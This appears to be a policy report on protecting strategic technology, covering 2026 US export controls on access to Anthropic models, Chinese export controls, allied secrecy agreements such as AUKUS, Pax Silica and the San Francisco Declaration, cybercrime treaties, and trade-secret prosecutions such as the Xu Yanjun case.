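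The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions. One lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the AI models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for using the first provision to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

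Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and argued that letters to individual companies did not need such a review.

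It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send questions and receive answers but never see the weights or the source code. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can recover some of the source code from it. The government's best reply may be that a rival can collect enough answers to train a similar model, a practice called distillation, but the rules do not treat the possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would expressly let BIS regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the agency lacks this power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed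 on 23 June.

Allies were angry that the order treated them like adversaries. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France said Europeans would not buy American models if Washington could "just flip the switch" overnight. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that EU officials raised the matter with the White House. G7 leaders met that week and discussed giving access to "trusted partners".

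The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

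Restricting the same models through the Wassenaar Arrangement would have taken at least a year and required Russia's consent. The American order worked within hours, but only because a single company, Anthropic, ran the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late to restrict access to them.

### China's controls on technology and algorithms

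China also restricts technology exports, although it doesn't belong to a regime that would require it to. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added technology that uses people's data to recommend content to them. The Trump administration was then trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. When the two governments outlined a TikTok deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm.

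China's Export Control Law followed in December 2020. It covers dual-use goods, technology and services, and allows the government to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls to harm China. The government has also protected industries where China leads. It banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets in 2023 and restricted some battery technology in 2025. In October 2025 it claimed authority over certain foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over products made with American technology. It suspended that measure a month later as part of a trade truce.

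Chinese officials condemn American export controls as an abuse of national security, while American officials call China's controls coercive. Both governments claim the right to decide which of their technologies are too important to sell abroad, and both have used that right as a bargaining tool. Chinese developers may now need their government's permission to move a valuable algorithm abroad, as American developers may.

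### Whether controls encourage theft and substitutes

Critics argue that a ban raises the value of stealing a technology. A company that can buy a machine has little reason to pay a spy for the drawings. A ban also guarantees customers to local manufacturers, who no longer have to compete with a better foreign product. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. Fudan University's account of the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026 describes Chinese chipmakers as rapidly expanding and cites figures showing that China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from more than 20% to around 5%.

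Defenders of the controls reply that selling the technology would not have prevented copying. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could take it apart and overtake its maker. The order of events partly supports them. Beijing set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Chinese groups were breaking into semiconductor companies in 2016, years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies in 2026, Beijing hesitated, objecting to giving the US government a share of the revenue and to having the chips tested in the United States, where it feared someone might tamper with them. Renewed American sales would probably not persuade China to give up its own chip industry.

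Controls can still speed up a programme that already exists, and the 41% figure does not measure how much they contributed. Defenders of controls can accept this and argue that a delay of a few years is worth having in a field that moves as fast as AI. That argument is weakest for model weights and software, because one successful theft can end the delay.

The case for substitutes is stronger among allies, many of which had been content to rely on American products. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that a total ban protects a technology for a while but pushes friendly countries to look for alternatives. Europe still depends on American chips and models, so it cannot replace them quickly. If it does replace them, Washington will have fewer products to withhold and will need European consent for controls it can now impose alone.

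## Agreements among allies to keep shared technology secret

Governments use export controls to decide whether a technology may leave the country. Once an ally has lawfully received the technology, keeping it secret depends on that ally's officials, companies and courts. Allies therefore sign agreements on how the recipient must protect it. The older agreements are binding treaties that mostly cover military secrets. Since December 2025, the United States and its partners have also signed political declarations on AI technology, most of which belongs to private companies.

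### How a security of information agreement works

A general security of information agreement sets the rules for the classified information that two governments exchange, meaning information that one of them has formally marked as secret. The United States has such agreements with dozens of countries. They don't oblige either government to share anything. Their terms vary little:

- A table matches the two countries' classification levels, so that each knows how to store the other's files. Britain abolished its "Confidential" level in 2014, and its newer agreements usually provide that it will treat a partner's Confidential files as Secret.
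- Only people who have passed a security check and need the information for their work may see it. Rank alone gives no right of access. A company must show that it can protect the files before it receives any.
- The recipient may not pass the information to a third country, or use it for another purpose, without the written consent of the government that supplied it.
- Security officials from each country may visit the other to see how it protects the files. They come by arrangement, not unannounced.
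- If files are lost or leaked, the recipient must report it at once, investigate, and tell its partner what it has done to prevent a repeat.

These rules work only if the recipient's own laws and practices support them. In early 2007 Japanese police investigating the immigration status of a Japanese petty officer's wife found data on Aegis, an American naval air-defence system, at his home. Copies had spread among sailors who had no need for them. The United States and Japan signed a security of information agreement that August, and in 2008 a Japanese court gave an officer who had passed on the data a suspended prison sentence. Japan adopted a broader secrecy law in 2013, with prison terms of up to ten years. A 2024 law extended security checks to people, including company employees, who handle sensitive economic information held by the government.

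The agreements usually leave disputes to consultation and rule out international courts. If one government breaks an agreement, the other's main sanction is to stop sharing. South Korea threatened this in August 2019, when it announced it would end its agreement with Japan. It was responding to Japan's tighter controls on exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, not to a leak. South Korea suspended its decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired, and fully restored the agreement in 2023. Both countries would have lost intelligence about North Korea, and the United States had pressed South Korea to stay in.

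These agreements generally do not cover a private company's secrets. The US government, for example, can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A chip design that a company developed with its own money does not qualify, even if it would be valuable to a foreign army. Patent law provides one of the few exceptions.

### One secret invention in two countries

Patent offices normally publish the inventions they protect, which would reveal the design of a weapon such as a new torpedo. Many governments can therefore order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in the United States in recent years. An order in one country does not keep a design secret if the inventor also applies in another country that publishes it. NATO members addressed this problem in a September 1960 agreement on the secrecy of defence inventions.

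Suppose a British company develops a coating that makes submarines harder to detect by sonar, and wants a patent in both Britain and the United States.

1. The company applies to the British patent office, which recognises the coating's military value and forbids publication. This makes Britain the "originating government".
2. The company asks Britain for permission to apply in the United States. Britain may refuse. If it agrees, the papers travel through secure government channels.
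3. Either Britain or the company asks the United States to keep the application secret. If the company asks, it must prove that Britain imposed secrecy and allowed the second application. The United States must then comply, but it may first require the company to give up any claim for compensation based solely on the secrecy.
4. American examiners assess the invention in secret. The United States grants no patent while its secrecy order lasts, but the company keeps its place ahead of later applicants.
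5. When Britain no longer needs the secrecy, it gives the United States six weeks' notice. It must consider American objections as far as possible, but the decision remains British. Both countries can then publish the application and grant the patent.

The 1960 agreement imposes an unusually clear duty, and a breach would be easy to notice because patent offices publish openly. The agreement has no inspectors or court, so it relies on national law. In Britain and the United States, an inventor who reveals a secret patent application can go to prison for up to two years.

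The agreement covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent, so it does not cover processes that companies keep as trade secrets. Membership is limited to NATO countries. Japan, which had no general system of secret patents until May 2024, has a separate arrangement with the United States.

### Submarine reactors under AUKUS

The strictest recent model is AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under the partnership, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had previously shared its submarine reactor technology only with Britain, starting in 1958.

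An agreement that took effect in February 2022 let the United States and Britain give Australia information about naval reactors. In January 2025 it was replaced by a broader agreement that also covers equipment and nuclear material and runs until 2075. Australia may not pass the information to unauthorised people or let it leave Australian control without consent. American rules restrict even unclassified details of naval reactors, which an ordinary security of information agreement would not cover. If Australia seriously broke the agreement, its partners could stop cooperating and demand the return of what they had supplied, though Australian engineers would still know how the returned parts worked.

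Criminal penalties are much harsher for disclosing nuclear secrets than for disclosing secret patents. An American who discloses nuclear secrets to harm the United States or help another country can face life imprisonment. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the American navy's reactor programme, offered submarine files to a foreign government, reportedly Brazil's, which gave his letter to the FBI. A court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison. The case also shows a limit of any agreement among allies, since the American authorities learned of the offer from the intended buyer.

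AUKUS also affects trade in other military technology. In September 2024 the United States dropped its licence requirement for many defence exports to approved companies and agencies in Australia and Britain, though it kept a list of excluded technologies. Congress had made the exemption conditional on the two allies having export controls comparable to American ones. Australia therefore made it a crime to give listed military or dual-use technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Some Australian researchers feared this would hamper work with foreign colleagues, but the law exempts basic research.

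### What Pax Silica promises

For AI, the United States chose a looser form of agreement, the Pax Silica Declaration, which it signed in Washington on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the full text published by the Australian Department of Industry, covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to "frontier foundation models".

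Most of the text is about investment and trade. The signatories want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to protect their companies from foreign overcapacity and dumping. In the one sentence about protecting technology, they say they "understand the importance of" cooperating to enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". They don't promise to adopt new policies or strengthen weak ones.

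The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* traces the idea of such a coalition to a series of American programmes on communications networks, minerals and chips that began in 2018. Pax Silica grew quickly. India signed in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35.

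India joined Pax Silica more to gain access to technology than to keep it secret. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put India in a middle group of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal of that approach, since its members "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

### The San Francisco Declaration

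On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

The main advance over the first declaration is a shared description of what needs protection. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, lists two categories. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that connect them. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge. A technology counts as sensitive if it could give a hostile actor who obtained it a large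 military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.

The second category covers theft, illicit transfers such as smuggling, and acquisition by hostile actors, which could include the lawful purchase of a company. Because it extends to software and knowledge, it could cover a developer's model weights and research secrets. But the declaration does not define hostile actors or specify how large an advantage must be, so each government can apply the description as it likes.

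On what the governments owe one another, the text is general. It calls for stronger enforcement of national protections and states that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". The practical work is left to five proposed working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of advanced AI in important industries;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for secure supply chains;
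- the security and resilience of advanced AI.

The first two groups concern growth. Only the last is mainly about protecting AI itself, though the groups on supply chains and hubs could help prevent smuggling.

Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. None appears to have signed by early December. The Dutch absence matters most, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not among the ten either.

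As part of the wider initiative, the US State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. The system would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to flag suspicious ones, which might help customs officers catch smuggled chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million had been spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract, which could be worth up to $50 million.

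### Access to American models for "trusted partners"

The December promise of access gave America's partners little protection. The June 2026 ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models also applied to Britain, which had signed the Pax Silica Declaration six months earlier. On 25 June, while the ban was still in force, the Commission announced that it had signed for the EU. The United States had broken no legal duty, because it had promised only to "endeavor" to provide access and had never defined a trusted partner.

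In mid-June, days after the ban began, G7 leaders discussed giving trusted partners access to American frontier models. They do not appear to have reached a public agreement on who would qualify or on what conditions. The US government instead drew up its own list of approved users before it lifted the ban.

The governments could borrow some terms from a security of information agreement. An ally could vet the people who use a powerful model, keep others from borrowing their accounts, and report misuse. In return, the United States could promise not to cut off access without notice. But those agreements are designed for recipients who hold the secret. A foreign ministry that uses an American model over the internet never receives the weights, so it can't leak them. Its staff might still use the model to attack computer systems, or someone might collect the model's answers to train a rival.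 A trusted-partner agreement would therefore have to regulate how partners use the model more than how they store secrets.

The allies also want guaranteed continued access, which secrecy agreements have never provided. Receiving classified files does not entitle a government to receive more later. Officials in Paris or Ottawa who build public services on an American model need it to keep working, and a promise of secrecy alone would not ensure that.

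### Research security in the G7

University research is harder to protect than classified files because scientists normally publish their results and work with colleagues abroad. "Research security" means protecting this work from theft and foreign interference while keeping as much of it open as possible. The G7 set up a working group on research security in 2021. In 2022 the group published common principles under which governments, funders and universities should share responsibility for assessing risks. It later added examples of good practice.

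The G7 principles are not binding, but governments can attach similar conditions to research grants, and a university that ignores those conditions can lose money. Since 2024, Canada's federal funders have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the project has ties to a listed foreign institution connected to military or security services. The United States tells universities that receive large sums of federal research money to run their own security programmes and asks grant applicants to disclose foreign funding and jobs.

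These checks can discourage useful cooperation, and researchers with Chinese connections may come under suspicion even when they have followed every rule. They also miss much AI work, because they rely on funders asking who is on a team, and the most capable models come from companies that don't depend on research grants.

### Duties, checks and penalties compared

| Agreement | Duty | Checking | Penalty |
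|---|---|---|---|
| Security of information agreements | Protect a partner's classified files and do not pass them on without consent | Arranged visits and reports of leaks | The partner stops sharing; national courts punish leakers |
| NATO agreement of 1960 | Keep an ally's defence invention secret until that ally releases it | No inspections, though publication would be visible | National courts punish people who reveal the invention |
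| AUKUS naval nuclear agreement | Keep reactor information, equipment and material under agreed controls | Government oversight under detailed security rules | Partners can end cooperation and demand the return of what they supplied; long prison terms for individuals |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Cooperate in enforcing each country's existing policies | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | Work together to protect broadly described technologies | None so far; working groups may propose some | None |
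| G7 research security principles | Assess risks in research partnerships | Left to funders and universities | Loss of grants where national rules provide for it |

Even the binding agreements provide no independent inspectors and no court to hear complaints between governments. They work mainly because each ally wants to keep receiving secrets and can prosecute its own citizens who leak them. Neither condition exists between rivals such as the United States and China.

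The binding agreements also cover information that is easy to recognise, because each file carries a mark and each government knows who may open it. The San Francisco Declaration covers technology owned by thousands of private companies, many of which employ foreign staff and sell worldwide. A government that promised to keep all of it secret would need new powers over those companies. That helps explain why ten very different countries could sign a declaration within a year of Pax Silica's launch, whereas a treaty would probably have taken much longer.

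### Arguments for and against the declarations

Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, argues that no country can protect AI technology alone. He told the Financial Times, as quoted in Open Magazine, that chip designs, chipmaking machines and the ports that ship the chips can all be in different countries. A thief who fails at the designer's office can try the foreign factory, so one careless partner can undo everyone else's precautions. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that combining a broad declaration with separate American deals has the advantage of letting each partner contribute what it does best.

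Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, called the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). He argued that a country becomes technologically independent through deep alliances, not by working alone.

Critics doubt that the signatures will change much. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the San Francisco Declaration creates no treaty obligations and that any concrete measure will need a later decision. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that Pax Silica should build on existing efforts, including AUKUS's work on advanced military technology. That would make sense for secrecy, since several signatories already have binding information agreements with the United States and could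 extend some of the rules in them to companies that volunteer.

Many partners worry more about depending on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment sees the initiative as a way to spread American technology and keep Chinese products out. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* warns that Europe, despite being home to ASML, bargains from a weak position because it lacks a common chip policy. Members may thus rely less on China by relying more on American companies, and the June ban showed that Washington is willing to cut off allies as well. A smaller ally may still accept that risk if its only alternative is worse technology.

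There is also opposition inside partner countries. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations in the Philippines have formed a network against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub. They fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous people.

China objects that the declarations divide the world into camps. After the San Francisco signing, its Foreign Ministry repeated that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that cutting China out of supply chains would not guarantee security and would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of a large market.

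Supporters reply that the declaration does not name China. India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* reports that the group calls itself a "positive-sum partnership" and denies being a containment coalition. The denial is not very convincing, since American officials openly discuss the group in terms of competition with China. The Chinese argument about costs is premature, because the declaration imposes no tariffs or export bans. That argument would be stronger if the working groups agreed on common restrictions, but most of the ten signatories trade too much with China to accept those lightly.

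## How theft is attributed, prosecuted and punished

When secret technology leaks inside an alliance, the ally's police and courts can usually punish the leaker. If a rival state may be behind a theft, however, the victim's government has to identify the thief largely without that state's help, then decide whether a trial, a sanction or a tariff is worth the trouble it will cause.

### What technical, intelligence and court evidence can show

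If an engine maker finds that someone has been copying its design files to an unknown server, it first has to decide whether to report the theft. The police may be able to help, but news of the theft can alarm investors, and a company that sells in the country it suspects may fear losing business there.

If a company reports a theft, investigators start with technical evidence. Logs on the company's network show which accounts the intruders used, when they were active and where the files went. The intruders' software, rented servers and working hours may match those in earlier cases. Such matches can link several thefts to one group, but they are weaker evidence of who employs it. Hackers route attacks through other people's computers and sometimes imitate one another. The software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the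 American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

Intelligence can show who gave the orders. A spy agency may have an informer, an intercepted message or access to the hackers' computers. Dutch intelligence officers reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched people enter its office through a security camera. Such evidence can be very strong, but outsiders normally cannot check it.

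Court evidence is easier to trust because the defendant can challenge it. With a warrant, American police can get emails and phone backups from an American internet company even if the suspect lives in China. These may include instructions from an official or messages about payment. But a criminal court decides only whether the accused person is guilty, not whether a state broke international law.

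The proof a government needs depends on what it wants to do. An American grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's side, can indict someone on probable cause. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. No treaty sets a standard of proof for one government to publicly accuse another.

### When a state is responsible for a hacker or a company

Lawyers decide whether a theft counts as a state's own act by using the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat most of their rules as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

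A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as an army unit or an intelligence agency, even when officers exceed their orders. Investigators can therefore tie a theft to a state by showing that the hacker was an intelligence officer doing his job. An officer who uses office equipment after hours to steal for private profit is a harder case, because a state is not responsible for purely private acts.

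A state is legally responsible for the acts of private hackers if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but it did not hold the United States responsible for their abuses, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

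In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, and two Chinese police officers. They alleged that i-Soon hacked some targets at officials' request, and hacked others on its own initiative before offering the data to government bureaus. If that is right, China is responsible for the thefts its officials requested, but buying data from the other thefts would not clearly make it responsible for them. A state can also become responsible by publicly adopting what private people did, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, but a secret purchase falls well short of that.

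The test is similar for companies. A state is responsible for a company's theft only if the state directed that particular theft or the company was using government powers given to it by law. Owning the company is not enough. A general duty to help the intelligence services, such as the one in China's 2017 law, is not an instruction to steal a particular design.

### Why governments withhold their proof

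A government that publishes intelligence can lose its source, which is as much a problem in a public accusation as in a WTO case. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, it published only an outline of the technical evidence, and many security experts were unconvinced. Newspapers reported weeks later that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain why the FBI was confident but published so little.

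The UN expert group that agreed on the 2015 voluntary norms also wrote that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts by other states. The United States and Britain say they have no legal duty to publish evidence before they respond. China regularly answers accusations by asking for proof. Little of the evidence is public, so governments outside the American alliance system have to decide whose assertions to believe.

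In American criminal cases, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified files with summaries, but if a summary would be unfair to the defendant, prosecutors may have to disclose the files or drop the charge. Victims also worry that a trial could reveal the secret that someone tried to steal. Prosecutors can reduce that risk by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, which generally doesn't require proof that the information was a trade secret.

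### What the two cybercrime treaties cover

Investigators often need evidence or suspects from another country. The main treaty for obtaining them is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention. It requires members to criminalize certain acts and help one another investigate them. A newer UN treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), takes much the same approach.

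Both treaties cover breaking into computers, intercepting private communications, damaging data or systems, supplying hacking tools, computer-related forgery and fraud, and child sexual abuse material. The Budapest Convention also covers copyright infringement on a commercial scale. Neither treaty includes a specific offence of stealing trade secrets.

That gap matters less for prosecuting hackers than insiders. Someone who breaks into a server to copy a turbine design commits illegal access whatever the files contain, but an engineer who copies files his job lets him open generally does not. A prosecutor might try the UN treaty's offence of "theft or fraud", which covers tricking someone through a computer into causing a loss of property, and the treaty counts intangible assets as property. An impostor who tricks an employee into emailing a formula might be committing this offence. But the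 company still has its formula, so a court may doubt that it has lost property rather than an advantage over its competitors.

The duty to share electronic evidence covers more crimes than the treaties' lists of offences. It extends to evidence of any crime under the Budapest Convention, and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, under the UN treaty. Trade secret theft can bring ten years in prison in both the United States and China, so police could request an engineer's emails even though his theft is not a treaty offence. They could also ask for the emails to be preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare the request.

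Governments have broad grounds for refusing to help with a foreign investigation. Under the Budapest Convention, a state may decline if it considers the offence political, or if helping is likely to harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". The UN treaty repeats the second ground. It also lets a state refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if its police could not legally do the same thing in a domestic case. The refusing state must give reasons, but it decides for itself what harms its security. A government that had ordered a theft could therefore refuse to let foreign police search its intelligence agency's servers. These grounds apply mainly between countries without their own treaty on legal assistance. The United States and China have had one since 2001, and it also allows refusals to protect essential interests.

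Neither treaty obliges a state to extradite its own citizens. If a state refuses extradition only because the suspect is its citizen, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. China does not extradite its citizens, so Chinese prosecutors would decide whether to charge a Chinese intelligence officer.

The treaties also have different members. The Budapest Convention had 82 parties by May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Its parties include the United States, Japan and most of Europe. China is neither a party nor an observer, and consistently backed Russia's campaign for a UN treaty instead, as EU Cyber Direct notes.

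The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All of them have opted out of the clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). China and Russia have signed. Russia's government planned to submit the treaty to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The United States has not signed, and a State Department spokesperson told The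 Record in October 2025 only that the United States "continues to review the treaty". The United States and China therefore have no cybercrime treaty in common, and they also have no extradition treaty.

Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 is to consider negotiating a protocol. According to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), China proposed in August 2026 that the protocol cover intellectual property offences, among many others. The EU and Norway have urged restraint, and Britain wants proof of a real gap that neither the convention nor other international agreements fill. Trade secret theft might be such a gap, because TRIPS does not require states to make it a crime. But China's proposal might lead to an offence that covers only piracy and counterfeits,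 and even if the offence were well drafted, states could still refuse to cooperate on security grounds.

### The trial of Xu Yanjun

American prosecutors have extradited one Chinese intelligence officer and tried him for economic espionage. The officer, Xu Yanjun, was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage* describes how, from December 2013, he invited experts at leading aviation companies to China, supposedly to lecture at a university. He paid for their travel and gave them a fee.

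One of the experts was an engineer at GE Aviation, near Cincinnati, which made jet engine fan blades and casings from composite materials that its competitors had been unable to match. He gave a talk in Nanjing in 2017, where Xu introduced himself under a false name as an official of a science association. The FBI learned of the trip and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. In early 2018 Xu asked him for technical details, and the engineer sent a document that GE had approved. Xu then asked for a list of the files on his work laptop and suggested a meeting in Europe.

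Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived for the meeting. The engineer faced no charges. Belgium extradited Xu to the United States that October, and China's foreign ministry said the Americans had invented the accusations.

Xu had backed up his phone to Apple's cloud service, so prosecutors could show the jury his messages and notes. In November 2021 the jury convicted him on all four counts: conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage, and conspiracy and attempt to steal trade secrets. A year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2024.

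Xu Jiaqiang, a software engineer who stole his employer's source code to benefit a Chinese government health commission, was sentenced to five years in prison after pleading guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*. The sentence was severe by the standards of such cases.

Xu Yanjun spent more than six and a half years in custody after his arrest, only about a third of his term. In November 2024 President Joe Biden granted him clemency, and the United States reportedly sent him and other Chinese prisoners home while China released the Americans Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung.

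The case avoided most of the usual obstacles. Xu was an officer of a state agency, so nobody had to trace a contractor's orders. He left China for a country that would extradite him, and he kept records where an American warrant could reach them. Because the charges were for attempt and conspiracy, prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese manufacturer had received anything. Other intelligence officers can avoid Xu's mistakes by staying at home, and those who are caught may hope for an exchange. But some suspects still travel. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing Covid-19 research for the state security service, after he flew to Milan. He denies the charges.

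### Penalties and how often governments have used them

| Response | What the United States must establish | Use against theft of commercial technology |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Probable cause to indict, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Many cases against insiders, and roughly ten rounds of charges against alleged Chinese state hackers since 2014, with few arrests |
| Sanctions under the 2022 act on trade secrets | Significant theft that poses a serious threat to the country | First used in February 2026 |
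| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a firm threatens national security or foreign policy | Rare, though the list includes hundreds of Chinese firms for other reasons |
| Section 301 tariffs | Unfair foreign trade practices | One investigation, which led to the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by the state they target | No publicly declared case |

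Charging hackers abroad, as in 2014 and 2018, mainly identifies them and keeps them from travelling. Insiders are much easier to prosecute because they usually live in the country where they steal. In January 2026, a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking AI secrets. Other countries are widening their laws. South Korea's main espionage offence used to cover only spying for an enemy, which in practice meant North Korea. An amendment that took effect in September 2026 extends it to spying for other foreign countries (Moon, 2026, *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft*).

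Governments can sanction people whom their police cannot arrest. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2022) requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets, and to impose sanctions on them. The theft must have contributed to, or be likely to cause, a serious threat to American security, foreign policy or economic stability. The law was still unused after its first 18 months, according to Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024).

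The first action, on 24 February 2026, targeted Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). One of the companies, known as Operation Zero, buys and resells ways to break into software, and lists the Russian government among its customers. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) explains that Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight such tools from the American defence contractor that employed him. The Treasury imposed sanctions at the same time under the 2015 executive order on hacking, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

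This was about as easy a case as the government could have chosen, because Williams had already pleaded guilty, the stolen goods were plainly a security risk, and the United States had little trade with Russia left to lose. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the government would use the act against a large Chinese manufacturer.

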